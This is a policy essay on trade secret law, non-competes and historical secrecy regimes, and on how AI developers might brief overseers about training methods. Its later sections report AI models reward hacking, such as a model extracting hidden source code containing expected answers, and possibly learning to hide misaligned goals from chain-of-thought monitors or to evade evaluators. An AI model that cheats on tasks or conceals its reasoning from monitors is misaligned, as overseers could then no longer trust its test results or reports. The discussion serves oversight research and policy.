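The higher courts held that Rieck had to pay for the remembered clients too. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, does not require a secret to be written down. The judges rejected an older "memory rule" that let former employees use customer names they remembered. They quoted a legal treatise's criticism that treating written and memorized lists differently places "a premium upon good memory and a penalty upon forgetfulness". Some courts disagreed at the time, including those in Georgia, which protected only written lists. Federal law now covers information "whether tangible or intangible", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

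The Washington judges also confirmed that former employees may use the general knowledge, skills and experience they gained on the job. Client names and policy expiration dates are easy to distinguish from skill at selling insurance, but a training method is harder to separate from skill at training models. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to AI companies, includes model architectures and optimization methods among the industry's trade secrets, but most AI engineers know a great deal about both from public research.

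Suppose an engineer has spent three years training language models. She can tell from an error curve that a training run is about to fail, a skill she could have learned at any developer. She also remembers an unpublished ratio of training text to model size that her employer found through hundreds of test runs, and this looks like a secret. Her sense of which settings to try first falls in between. It comes partly from published papers and partly from those test runs, and she may not know which part came from where.

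Akhlaghi (2026), a lawyer who advises startups, writes in an article about Apple's suit against OpenAI that general knowledge is in a person's mind, not in confidential paperwork or on a laptop they failed to return. This test works for cases about copied files, but the Nowogroski ruling shows that a secret can also be in a person's mind. In the PepsiCo case, discussed below, a federal appeals court instead contrasted general skills with specific plans or processes that the employer developed, that others in the industry do not know, and that give the employer an advantage. The unpublished ratio fits that description, but the engineer's sense of where to start fits it only partly.

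Knowledge of failed experiments is particularly awkward for trade secret law. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act lets a company claim as a secret the finding that a process does not work. An engineer who remembers that a method failed twice can't approach that method as if she didn't know. To avoid using the secret, she would have to let her new colleagues spend money on an experiment she expects to fail.

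A researcher may be liable for misappropriating an idea even if she devised it herself. The Nowogroski judges cited a Pennsylvania ruling that an employee could misappropriate a customer list he had compiled himself. Recruits often bring their own earlier ideas, as Singh and Agrawal found, so this rule could cover much of what they know. An employer also has to describe the secret precisely enough for a court to judge it. That can mean explaining an unpublished training method to lawyers and expert witnesses, usually under a court order to keep it confidential.

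### When telling someone is a crime

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, under which prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, makes some leaks a crime. *Theft of trade secrets*, the U.S. Code section on theft for private benefit, covers anyone who steals a secret, takes it without authorization or obtains it by deception. It also covers anyone who, without authorization, copies, sketches, photographs, downloads, sends, "communicates, or conveys" it. Knowingly receiving a stolen secret is also a crime, as is attempting or conspiring to commit any of these acts.

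An employee who learns a training method at work and remembers it has not committed any of the prohibited acts listed above. Explaining the method to a competitor is one of those acts, even if the employee never copied a file, and it carries the same maximum sentence as downloading.

Prosecutors must also prove, as they did in Ding's case, that the defendant intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended to harm the owner or knew that harm would result. The defendant must also have acted knowingly, but the Congressional Research Service reports some dispute over whether that means knowing that the information was a trade secret or only that it was proprietary. The difference could matter for AI researchers who are unsure what counts as secret.

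These requirements exclude many of the leaks that experts worry about. A researcher who lets a detail slip at a party does not intend to benefit anyone. If a foreign agent tricked the researcher into revealing it, the agent may have committed a crime but the researcher probably has not. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, the theft section also would not cover someone who publishes a training recipe on principle, without intending any economic benefit. The separate offense of economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison, does not require intent to benefit anyone economically or to harm the owner. It requires that the person have a foreign benefit in mind, which prosecutors could not show in Ding's case.

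### Orders that keep a person out of a job

An employer can ask a court to act before a former employee has told a rival anything. In a 1963 case, B.F. Goodrich tried to stop Donald Wohlgemuth, who managed its spacesuit department, from taking its secrets to International Latex. According to the law firm FisherBroyles (2026), the Ohio appeals court let him take the job but ordered him not to disclose the secrets. The court had no evidence that he had disclosed any, but it reasoned that an injunction can prevent a wrong that has not happened yet.

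In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court went further. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its confidential prices and marketing plans for 1995. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, which sold the rival drink Gatorade. PepsiCo argued that he could not help using what he knew when making decisions for Quaker. It did not claim that he had taken any documents.

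The trial judge kept Redmond out of the job through May 1995 and barred him permanently from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The appeals court upheld both orders, accepting that he would rely on those secrets unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". Lawyers call this argument inevitable disclosure. *Locating Inevitable Disclosure's Place in Trade Secret Analysis*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, places it between the secrets employees must keep and the general knowledge they may use.

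The appeals court required more than a similar job at a competitor to justify keeping Redmond from working there. It cited two earlier cases in which employers had lost because they could show only that skilled people were moving to a rival. Redmond knew specific secret plans for the coming year that were directly relevant to decisions he would be making in the new job. The trial judge also found that he had lied about the job offer, which mattered a great deal because his own word would be the only practical check on whether he was using the secrets. The ban on working lasted less than six months, while many of the plans were still current.

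California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a case about Doug Whyte, a sales executive who had left the lockmaker Schlage for its competitor Kwikset. According to FindLaw's *California Court Rejects “Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine” But Acknowledges Availability of Injunctive Relief*, the appeals court objected that the doctrine turns a promise of confidentiality into a ban on competing, after the fact and without the employee's consent. California judges can still act against "threatened" misappropriation, but the article argues that this is hard to distinguish from inevitable disclosure, because similar jobs, fierce competition and dishonesty can be evidence of either.

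The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue over trade secrets in federal court, falls between the two cases. A judge may not use it to stop a person from taking a job. The judge may put conditions on the job, but only based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and not "merely on the information the person knows". An AI company therefore can't get such conditions under the federal act just by showing that a researcher knows its training recipe. Copied files can supply the evidence it needs, as xAI's suit against Xuechen Li showed.

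### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete is a contract in which an employee agrees not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. To enforce one, the employer has to show only that the person has joined a competitor, not which of their memories are secret. California has banned non-competes since the 19th century. Its statute, quoted in FindLaw's *Trade Secret Developments in California*, voids any contract that restrains someone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business". Since 2024 the state has also forbidden employers to enforce non-competes that employees signed elsewhere.

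California's ban on non-competes still lets employers bar employees from competing with them during their employment, according to *Techno Lite, Inc. v. Emcod, LLC* (Justia). This matters for garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll through a notice period but does no work and loses access to files. A Californian company might not be able to hold an unwilling researcher to a long notice period, though, because a court might treat it as a non-compete.

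Other places are more permissive. A 2025 Florida law allows non-competes of up to four years for some highly paid employees. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025.

English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was using non-competes of six months for some staff on its Gemini models and up to a year for some senior researchers, who were paid during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape their notice periods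 and non-competes. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. In November 2025 the British government published a paper on possible reforms, including a limit on the length of non-competes and an outright ban.

### What non-competes do to job moves and research

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but a 1985 reform of its competition law repealed the ban, apparently without legislators noticing. This accident let researchers measure the effect of the change. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patents to track inventors' moves between employers, comparing Michigan with states that continued not to enforce non-competes. After the repeal, Michigan inventors' mobility fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The fall was roughly twice as large for inventors with firm-specific skills or in narrow technical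 fields, and many AI researchers fit that description.

In a 2006 study, Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used a monthly government survey to examine job changes in California, which bans non-competes. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers at a rate about 40% above the average for the computer workers in the sample. Computer workers elsewhere in California also moved often, which is consistent with the ban being a cause. But the researchers found no such difference in other industries, although the ban covers those too. The ban may allow frequent moves without being enough to cause them.

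Newer studies suggest that the restrictions can also lower pay and reduce innovation. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that after Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, mobility rose by 11% and pay for new hires by 4%. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) used changes in many states' laws to estimate that a typical increase in enforceability reduced patenting, weighted by citations, by 16–19% over the next ten years. A company may keep more of its ideas under such rules but also learn less from others, as von Hippel argued about steel engineers.

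None of these studies measured leaks. In the earlier example of 50 people who know a training method that stays valuable for two years, an 8% fall in departures would reduce the number who leave in that time from about ten to about nine. A one-year non-compete would have a much larger effect, because only the five or so who leave in the first year could start work at a rival before the method loses its value. A method that stays valuable for four months would be out of date before any of them started. This assumes that they all obey the contract, tell nobody in the meantime, and don't avoid the restriction by moving abroad or to another state. A later study by Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that Michigan's change in the law drove inventors, especially those with the most influential patents, to states that did not enforce non-competes.

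### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans

Britain once tried to keep ideas in by stopping the people who knew them from leaving. A 1718 law made it a crime to recruit skilled workers to practice their trades abroad. By 1750 a recruiter faced a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker. Artisans abroad who did not come home within six months of an official warning could lose their right to own or inherit property in Britain. Other laws banned exporting textile machinery, and later models and plans of it.

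In a 1977 article covering 1780 to 1843, the historian David Jeremy concluded that British laws against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery failed to stop the outflow. Customs officers could search a ship for machines, although exporters took them apart and hid the pieces among other goods. Skilled workers were harder to identify, because they could claim to be farmhands and a search would find nothing on them.

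Samuel Slater, who had trained at a cotton mill in Derbyshire, sailed to New York in 1789 without drawings or models. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought some spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt the machinery from memory with local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 it was spinning cotton. Brown already had money, workers and rough machines, so he was well placed to use what Slater knew.

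Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 after a committee heard evidence of how poorly it worked. It began licensing machinery exports in 1825 but did not end the ban on them until 1843. The laws had treated people and machines separately, much as companies now treat ideas and files. The controls on machines lasted longer, perhaps because officials could inspect machines.

### Information that is secret from the start

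The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controls the information itself. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as it exists, without an official classifying it. A physicist who works out a new bomb design at home has created restricted data. Sharing restricted data with intent to harm the United States or help another country can lead to life imprisonment, whether the person hands over a blueprint or explains the design aloud.

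Under the law, staff who need restricted data must pass a background investigation and receive a security clearance, and they remain bound by the secrecy rules after they leave. This gives the government a list of people who have seen the data and a way to punish those who talk, but it does not remove what anyone already knows. The 1946 act cut off Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. They used what they remembered to help build a plutonium bomb, which Britain tested in October 1952.

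In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September, while the magazine was appealing, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case and the article appeared. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the "born secret" rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

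A law like the Atomic Energy Act would be harder to apply to AI. The US government paid for most early research on nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted to build one also needed uranium or plutonium, which officials could track. Companies and universities in many countries develop AI training methods and have already published much of the groundwork. Even under the Act, secrecy is of limited use once outsiders can work out the same answer themselves.

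### What a court can order after the idea is out

Once a former employee has explained a training method to a rival, a judge can order both of them not to use it or pass it on. The order can cover the rival only if the rival knew, or had reason to know, that the method came from someone with a duty to keep it secret. A company has reason to know if a recruit says "this is how we did it at my last job," but may not if a new engineer simply makes a good suggestion.

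Judges can also move the recruit to other work or have an outside expert inspect the rival's code. Inspection may show that the rival used the disputed method, but not always where its engineers got it. Even when the finding is clear, the company can't remove one training idea from a finished model's weights the way it can delete a stolen file. A judge might order the company to stop using the model. Consumer law offers a partial precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. That case was about data, and deleting a model would not stop its developers from remembering how they trained it.

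If the idea becomes public, the person who leaked it may still owe damages, but competitors who learn it from a published paper are generally free to use it. Under federal law, the owner can recover its own losses and the other side's gains from the theft, and a judge can add up to twice that amount if the theft was willful and malicious. An individual engineer probably can't pay what a frontier training method is worth, so the owner has a strong incentive to sue the engineer's new employer as well.

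Under the Uniform Act, a judge can keep an order in place after the secret is out, for long enough to remove the head start the rival gained from the leak. How long the order lasts depends on how soon the rival would have found the idea without help. If that would have taken four months and the case takes two years to reach trial, the head start will be over before the final ruling. An owner that did not obtain an emergency order at the beginning will then have only a claim for money.

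## What overseers need to know about training methods

A court can do little to recover an idea once it has spread, so a developer has good reason to tell overseers only what they need to know. That depends on what they are trying to find out. For example, an overseer who wants to know whether a safety test still applies doesn't need enough detail to rebuild the model.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list two open research questions: how much governments should see of private AI development, and how developers can protect algorithmic secrets. The two are hard to answer separately because each additional person who learns a secret could pass it on.

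### Five questions and three levels of detail

Five questions about training cover much of what overseers need in order to judge how far to trust a finished model:

- Did training reward or penalize the model's written reasoning? If so, the reasoning is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.
- What behavior did the rewards favor? The model may have learned to satisfy the scoring without doing what its developers wanted.
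- Did the developer remove or add data on dangerous subjects, such as making pathogens?
- Has a change in method made earlier safety tests out of date?
- How much compute did training use?

A developer can answer an overseer's question with a yes or no, a description, or the full method in enough detail for a competent engineer to repeat the work. The table gives a typical answer at each level and, in parentheses, a judgment of how much that answer would help a capable rival plan its next model.

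| Question | Yes or no | Description | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the written reasoning rewarded or penalized? | "No grader saw it" (very low) | Models and share of attempts affected, effect on scores (low) | Grader instructions, reward formula, number of attempts (high) |
| What did the rewards favor? | "Some rewards depended on users' ratings" (very low) | Types of task, what graders looked for, known ways of cheating (medium) | All the tasks, graders and settings (very high) |
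| Was dangerous data removed or added? | "We removed text on making pathogens" (very low) | Subjects, share of text removed, what the model still knows (low) | Filter code and the removed text (low for a rival, high for someone seeking a weapon) |
| Are earlier safety tests out of date? | "Yes, repeat the tests for cheating" (low to medium) | Which stage changed and what may behave differently (medium to high) | The new method (very high) |
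| How much compute? | "More than 10²⁵ operations" (very low) | The total, and the split between pretraining and post-training (medium) | Size, length and settings of each run (high) |

Rivals would learn little from most leaked yes-or-no answers because they already know the choice exists. Every developer knows that it could filter out text about pathogens, so learning that a competitor does this changes little. But a leaked "yes, the method has changed" could give rivals a hint, as OpenAI's preview of o1 did.

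Some parts of a training method are easier to protect than others. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal from an organization that tests models for deception, separates "diffuse" information, which is valuable only in bulk, from "concentrated" information, which a few sentences can convey. Training examples are diffuse, so a limit on outgoing traffic can protect them while an overseer searches them on the developer's own machines. Such a limit does not protect model architecture or the details of training algorithms, because they are concentrated.

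### Whether training graded the reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read it to find out why the model did something. In 2025 OpenAI described training a model to write code that passed a set of tests. The model found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly all its training tasks. A second model, which read the first model's chain of thought, actions and answers, was very good at spotting the cheating.

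A model's reasoning is useful evidence only if the model has no incentive to make it look good. If the grader that scores the model's attempts during reinforcement learning reads the reasoning as well as the answer, the model can earn a better score by leaving out thoughts that would count against it. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants assessors to ask whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what the developers intended.

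The first level of detail takes only a sentence. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. From this, an overseer can conclude that the graders gave the model no direct reason to tidy up its reasoning. A rival learns almost nothing, because OpenAI had already published its policy against grading the chain of thought and its reasons for it.

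But a short answer can be wrong even if nobody lies. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. An employee who had answered "no" before the company's new automated system found the error would have been honest but mistaken. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic also accidentally exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in training its Claude Mythos model to the reward system, and the same unnoticed fault affected two other models.

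A description is more useful to an overseer. OpenAI showed a draft of its disclosure to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Letting a grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores, and a test of how well a monitor could follow the model's reasoning gave about the same result throughout. These details would not help a competitor train a model.

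Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning things like a misaligned goal of gaining power.

The remaining doubt is about effects too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect. The reviewer supposes that the model mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the attempts this grader scored, and that the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 attempts in every million. The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. Over a long enough training run, the model might learn not to mention the goal without any change in OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely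 but could not share their reasons.

Whether 15 attempts in a million could teach a model anything depends on the size of the run. If the run covered 10 trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, about 150 million tokens would have carried the signal. If it covered 1 trillion, about 15 million would have. Redwood Research calls the scale of reinforcement learning the most important fact missing from OpenAI's disclosure, and says the company left it out because it is commercially sensitive. A rival would want that number, because post-training now accounts for much of the progress in AI.

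An overseer may not need to know how many attempts were graded in a training run. The review suggests that OpenAI publish the average difference between scores from graders that saw the reasoning and graders that did not, divided by the normal spread of scores. The reviewer estimates that if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread, a run affects the chain of thought about as much as one that is one ten-thousandth as long and graded only on the reasoning. With 50 million graded attempts, to take an invented number, that would be equivalent to 5,000 attempts graded only on the reasoning. A developer could report the 5,000 and keep the 50 million secret.

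Overseers could then compare that figure with experiments on how much grading it takes to distort a chain of thought. OpenAI has run such experiments, and all but one of them graded more samples than the accidents affected in any released model. The experiments tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer would like them repeated for rarer and more worrying content, such as mentions of misaligned goals. The reviewer also warns that the proportional rule behind the estimate is only an approximation, and that teams at frontier companies probably know more about it.

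### What the rewards favored

A model can do well in training without learning what its developers meant to teach. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program rewarded for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. According to Apollo Research, which worked on the study with OpenAI, reinforcement learning of the kind used for released models increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards.

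An overseer who doesn't know what behavior training rewarded can misread a test result. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

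An overseer who is told the types of task and the known ways of cheating may still not understand why the model cheats. Apollo Research distinguishes a local fault, such as one bad set of example answers, from a general pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks. A local fault is easier to fix, so a developer's staff have an incentive to conclude that they found one. To tell the two apart, an overseer may have to read records of the training attempts, and understanding those requires concentrated information such as the reward objective and how the developer filters out bad attempts. Information about rewards is therefore where a developer's interest in secrecy conflicts most with an overseer's need for detail.

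### Dangerous data, changed methods and compute

Developers already publish some information about their training data, but rarely as much as an overseer needs. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it uses classifiers to help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content, such as explicit sexual material involving minors. Its description for GPT-5 a year earlier is almost the same. A reader can't tell from either passage whether the company removed text about pathogens. Disclosing that would help a rival very little. A detailed list of the removed documents would be dangerous, though, because someone trying to make a weapon could use it as a reading list.

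Tests go out of date when a model changes in a way their designers did not anticipate. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. A training change that makes a model more aware of being tested could therefore make a test unreliable without changing the ability it measures. Overseers need to know that such a change happened and which tests it affects, but not always how the developer made it.

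Apollo Research proposes that developers keep a log of their decisions during training. Each entry would record what staff noticed, such as a burst of cheating by the model, and what they did about it, such as fixing a grader or adding new examples. A redacted version could go to outside reviewers. Apollo thinks developers would accept this much more readily than an inspection of their data.

Compute is the easiest of the five to report, because a developer can disclose that a model is above a threshold without telling rivals anything they could not guess. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. In 2025, METR urged American policymakers to prepare to require reports of training runs above some scale.

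An exact total can reveal more, especially alongside the model's size. Suppose that DeepMind, before publishing the Chinchilla paper, had told an overseer in confidence that its new model had 70 billion parameters and used 5.76 × 10²³ operations. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the amount of training text:

D = 5.76 × 10²³ / (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens

Chinchilla's parameter count and training compute imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, so anyone who saw both numbers could have worked out the ratio DeepMind had found. Rounding the compute to the nearest power of ten would have blurred the ratio to somewhere between 11 and 108. Even that range would have been a strong hint, because GPT-3 and Gopher had used fewer than two tokens per parameter. An overseer who needs only one of the numbers is safer not asking for both.

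### What the EU requires developers to document

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the number of parameters, training methods and main design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for, how they obtained and filtered the data, and the compute they used. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form for this. According to The Decoder, the form's subjects include model architecture, training methods, data sources and energy use.

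According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, developers should give certain items in the form to companies that build products on the model, without being asked. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and national authorities get their items only on request, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose. A thief could therefore take from the AI Office only the answers it has already requested. The public gets a summary of the training content that names the main data collections and describes other sources in narrative form. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

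The Commission used its new enforcement powers over these models within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they included leading developers.

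None of these subjects directly covers rewards or chains of thought, though the Commission could ask about them under the same powers. Every request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to it, including its source code. European law therefore gives the regulator a way to get the full method, but only after the developer has had a chance to answer with less detail.

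### What developers tell outside evaluators

Evaluators who work with developers by agreement have sometimes received more information about training than the public has. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received access to the finished model, a version without some of its safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to key claims in a questionnaire that METR had used in an earlier risk assessment. Updating old answers takes little work and lets the evaluator compare the two sets to learn whether a method has changed.

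The evaluation took place under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public facts, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

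METR had tried a similar approach a year earlier. OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" of facts about GPT-5, and METR (2025) reports that the answers made it more confident in its own results. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later said that the published report left out some of the checklist's details and specific wording, but that none of the omissions affected the conclusions. The public therefore can't check all the facts behind METR's verdict.

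### Whether coarse answers are enough

METR's experience supports the view that overseers can manage with short answers. An evaluator with good access to a model can also compare what the developer says with how the model behaves. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, since a model that had learned to hide its intentions would probably have cheated less visibly. That fits OpenAI's claim that it does not train against the chain of thought. A developer that gives false answers also risks fines in Europe, and its staff, who know the truth, can use the whistleblower channel that the AI Office has opened. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that regulators can also interview employees during investigations.

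Skeptics reply that an overseer who can't see the method can't catch a misleading summary, and that a summary can be literally true and still mislead. For example, a developer could truthfully say that graders never see the chain of thought, though training may still shape it. A developer that notices alarming reasoning can add training examples whose reasoning looks better, and Apollo Research argues that doing this often enough becomes hard to distinguish from training against the chain of thought directly. Redwood Research adds that a model can inherit unreliable reasoning from an earlier model whose outputs it trained on, and that rewarding answers alone can also change the reasoning. An overseer would have to know about these possibilities to ask about them.

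Testing the model also becomes a weaker check as models improve. METR says that if later models misbehaved much less, it might worry more, because the models could have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would take deep access to internal systems, which an evaluation just before release does not provide.

How much this matters depends partly on how far the overseer trusts the developer. The Redwood reviewer found OpenAI's account of the grading error very reasonable assuming the missing facts would support it, but "absolutely not convincing" assuming OpenAI had reported selectively to make its case. Courts have faced a similar problem with proprietary software. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal objects that courts too often refuse defendants access to the source code behind evidence used to convict them. A defendant who gets only the software's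 result can't show that the code is faulty.

A developer's description of its compute and dangerous data is usually enough, since a large training run is hard to hide and an evaluator can test what a model knows about pathogens. Skeptics of such descriptions have the better argument on written reasoning and rewards, because both OpenAI and Anthropic unintentionally got simple facts about written reasoning wrong. But not every overseer has to learn the training method to check a description of the rewards. Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer examine the sensitive material and report only a conclusion. It also wants these reviewers to work with several developers to build expertise, which would leave each reviewer knowing several competitors' unpublished methods.

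## How to brief overseers when ideas cannot be taken back

A developer can close a departing overseer's account, but the overseer will still know the ideas from the briefing. The risk of a leak therefore depends on former overseers as well as current ones for as long as the ideas have value.

### Counting exposed persons

Suppose an oversight body has N seats. If its members only consult files on the developer's systems, the developer can cut off each member who leaves and give the successor access, so only N people can leak the files at any time. Members who learn an idea keep it. With terms of T years, N/T members leave each year. If the idea stays valuable for S years, everyone who left within the past S years still knows something a rival could use. The number of exposed persons is then:

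N + (N/T) × S

This equals N × (1 + S/T), so the increase depends on how long the idea lasts relative to a member's term. The table shows the result for a 20-seat body with two-year terms, which loses ten members a year.

| What members have | Exposed persons | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Access to files | 20 | 4% |
| An idea with a four-month shelf life | 23 | 5% |
| An idea with a one-year shelf life | 30 | 6% |
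| An idea with a two-year shelf life | 40 | 8% |
| An idea with a five-year shelf life | 70 | 13% |

The last column assumes that each exposed person has a 0.2% chance of leaking in any one year, so the chance that at least one of n people leaks is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. The 0.2% is an invented figure. If each person's chance were 2%, the yearly risk would be 33% for 20 people and 76% for 70.

The developer's own staff can leak the idea too. Suppose 1,000 of them know it, 15% leave each year, and their replacements learn it as well. After five years, 1,750 current and former staff know the idea, and the 70 overseers add only 4% more. Overseers with two-year terms turn over faster than staff, so an average of 3.5 people learn the idea per overseer's seat, compared with 1.75 per staff job.

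The 4% probably understates the risk of briefing overseers, because the example is unrealistic. At the same 0.2% rate, 1,750 people would leak the idea three or four times a year, so it would be very unlikely to stay secret for five years. An idea that stays secret that long is more likely to be one that few people know. In the earlier example of 50 people who know a training method, with 10% of them leaving each year, 75 people would know it after five years. The overseers would nearly double that number and raise the yearly chance of a leak from 14% to 25%.

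The formula applies to a body that has existed for at least S years and tells every new member about every idea that still has value. A new body starts with 20 exposed people and adds ten a year, so it takes five years to reach 70. If the developer briefs only the members serving when it adopts a method, the number stays at 20. Longer service also reduces exposure. If the body reappoints half the members whose terms end each year, 45 people are exposed after five years instead of 70.

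The figure of 20 for files assumes that members can't remember what they read, but they can remember a rule as short as Chinchilla's.

The calculation also assumes that serving and former members are equally likely to leak, although former members have no post to lose and may want a job at a rival. If former members were five times as likely to leak, the yearly risk with 70 exposed people would be 42%. Leaks may not be independent either, since one hidden microphone could record everything that 20 people hear in a room. The formula leaves out anyone the overseers tell, such as advisers.

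### RAND's five security levels

RAND's main defense for ideas is compartmentalization, dividing secrets so that each person learns only the part needed for the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with Dr. Chen, the fictional researcher whose colleague pasted a training recipe into a chat channel. Her team chooses training data, so she needs to learn only how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data from the team that owns it.

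RAND matches each of its five levels to an attacker of a certain strength. The table shows how Dr. Chen gets her answer at each level.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Very small |
| 2 | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Small |
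| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider | An authorized colleague writes a summary, and the system logs the transfer | Noticeable |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden marker | Limits on travel, remote work and social media |
| 5 | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | Two people write it, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on a physical device | Separate secure buildings, and possibly living on site |

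From the second level upward, Dr. Chen gets the answer without the recipe, though at the second level only managers' judgment keeps the recipe from her. At the third, each compartment has a code word and its own nondisclosure agreement, and software monitors for unusual transfers and would raise an alert if an employee asked for material from many compartments. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every server in Dr. Chen's compartment still can't read the recipe. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through administrators who are allowed to know that she asked but not to see the technical content.

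The measures at the higher levels take years to prepare. Secure buildings need special construction and official approval, and some measures may be impossible without government help. At the fifth level, staff in the most sensitive compartments can't work in any others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this particularly hard for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The rules also allow no exceptions when a system fails.

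An overseer, like Dr. Chen, needs to know something about a recipe but has no reason to learn all of it. But Dr. Chen can usually trust a colleague's summary, while an overseer has to consider that the developer may have left something out. The fifth level would also make international oversight difficult, because it restricts the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign governments. An American developer that followed this rule could not routinely explain its training methods to the European Commission's AI Office.

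### Six ways to brief an overseer

A developer can control how much an overseer learns by choosing how to share the information. The table compares six formats.

| Format | What stays in files | What stays in heads | What the overseer can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Originals, which never leave the developer's premises | Any idea short enough to remember | The documents the developer has put in the room |
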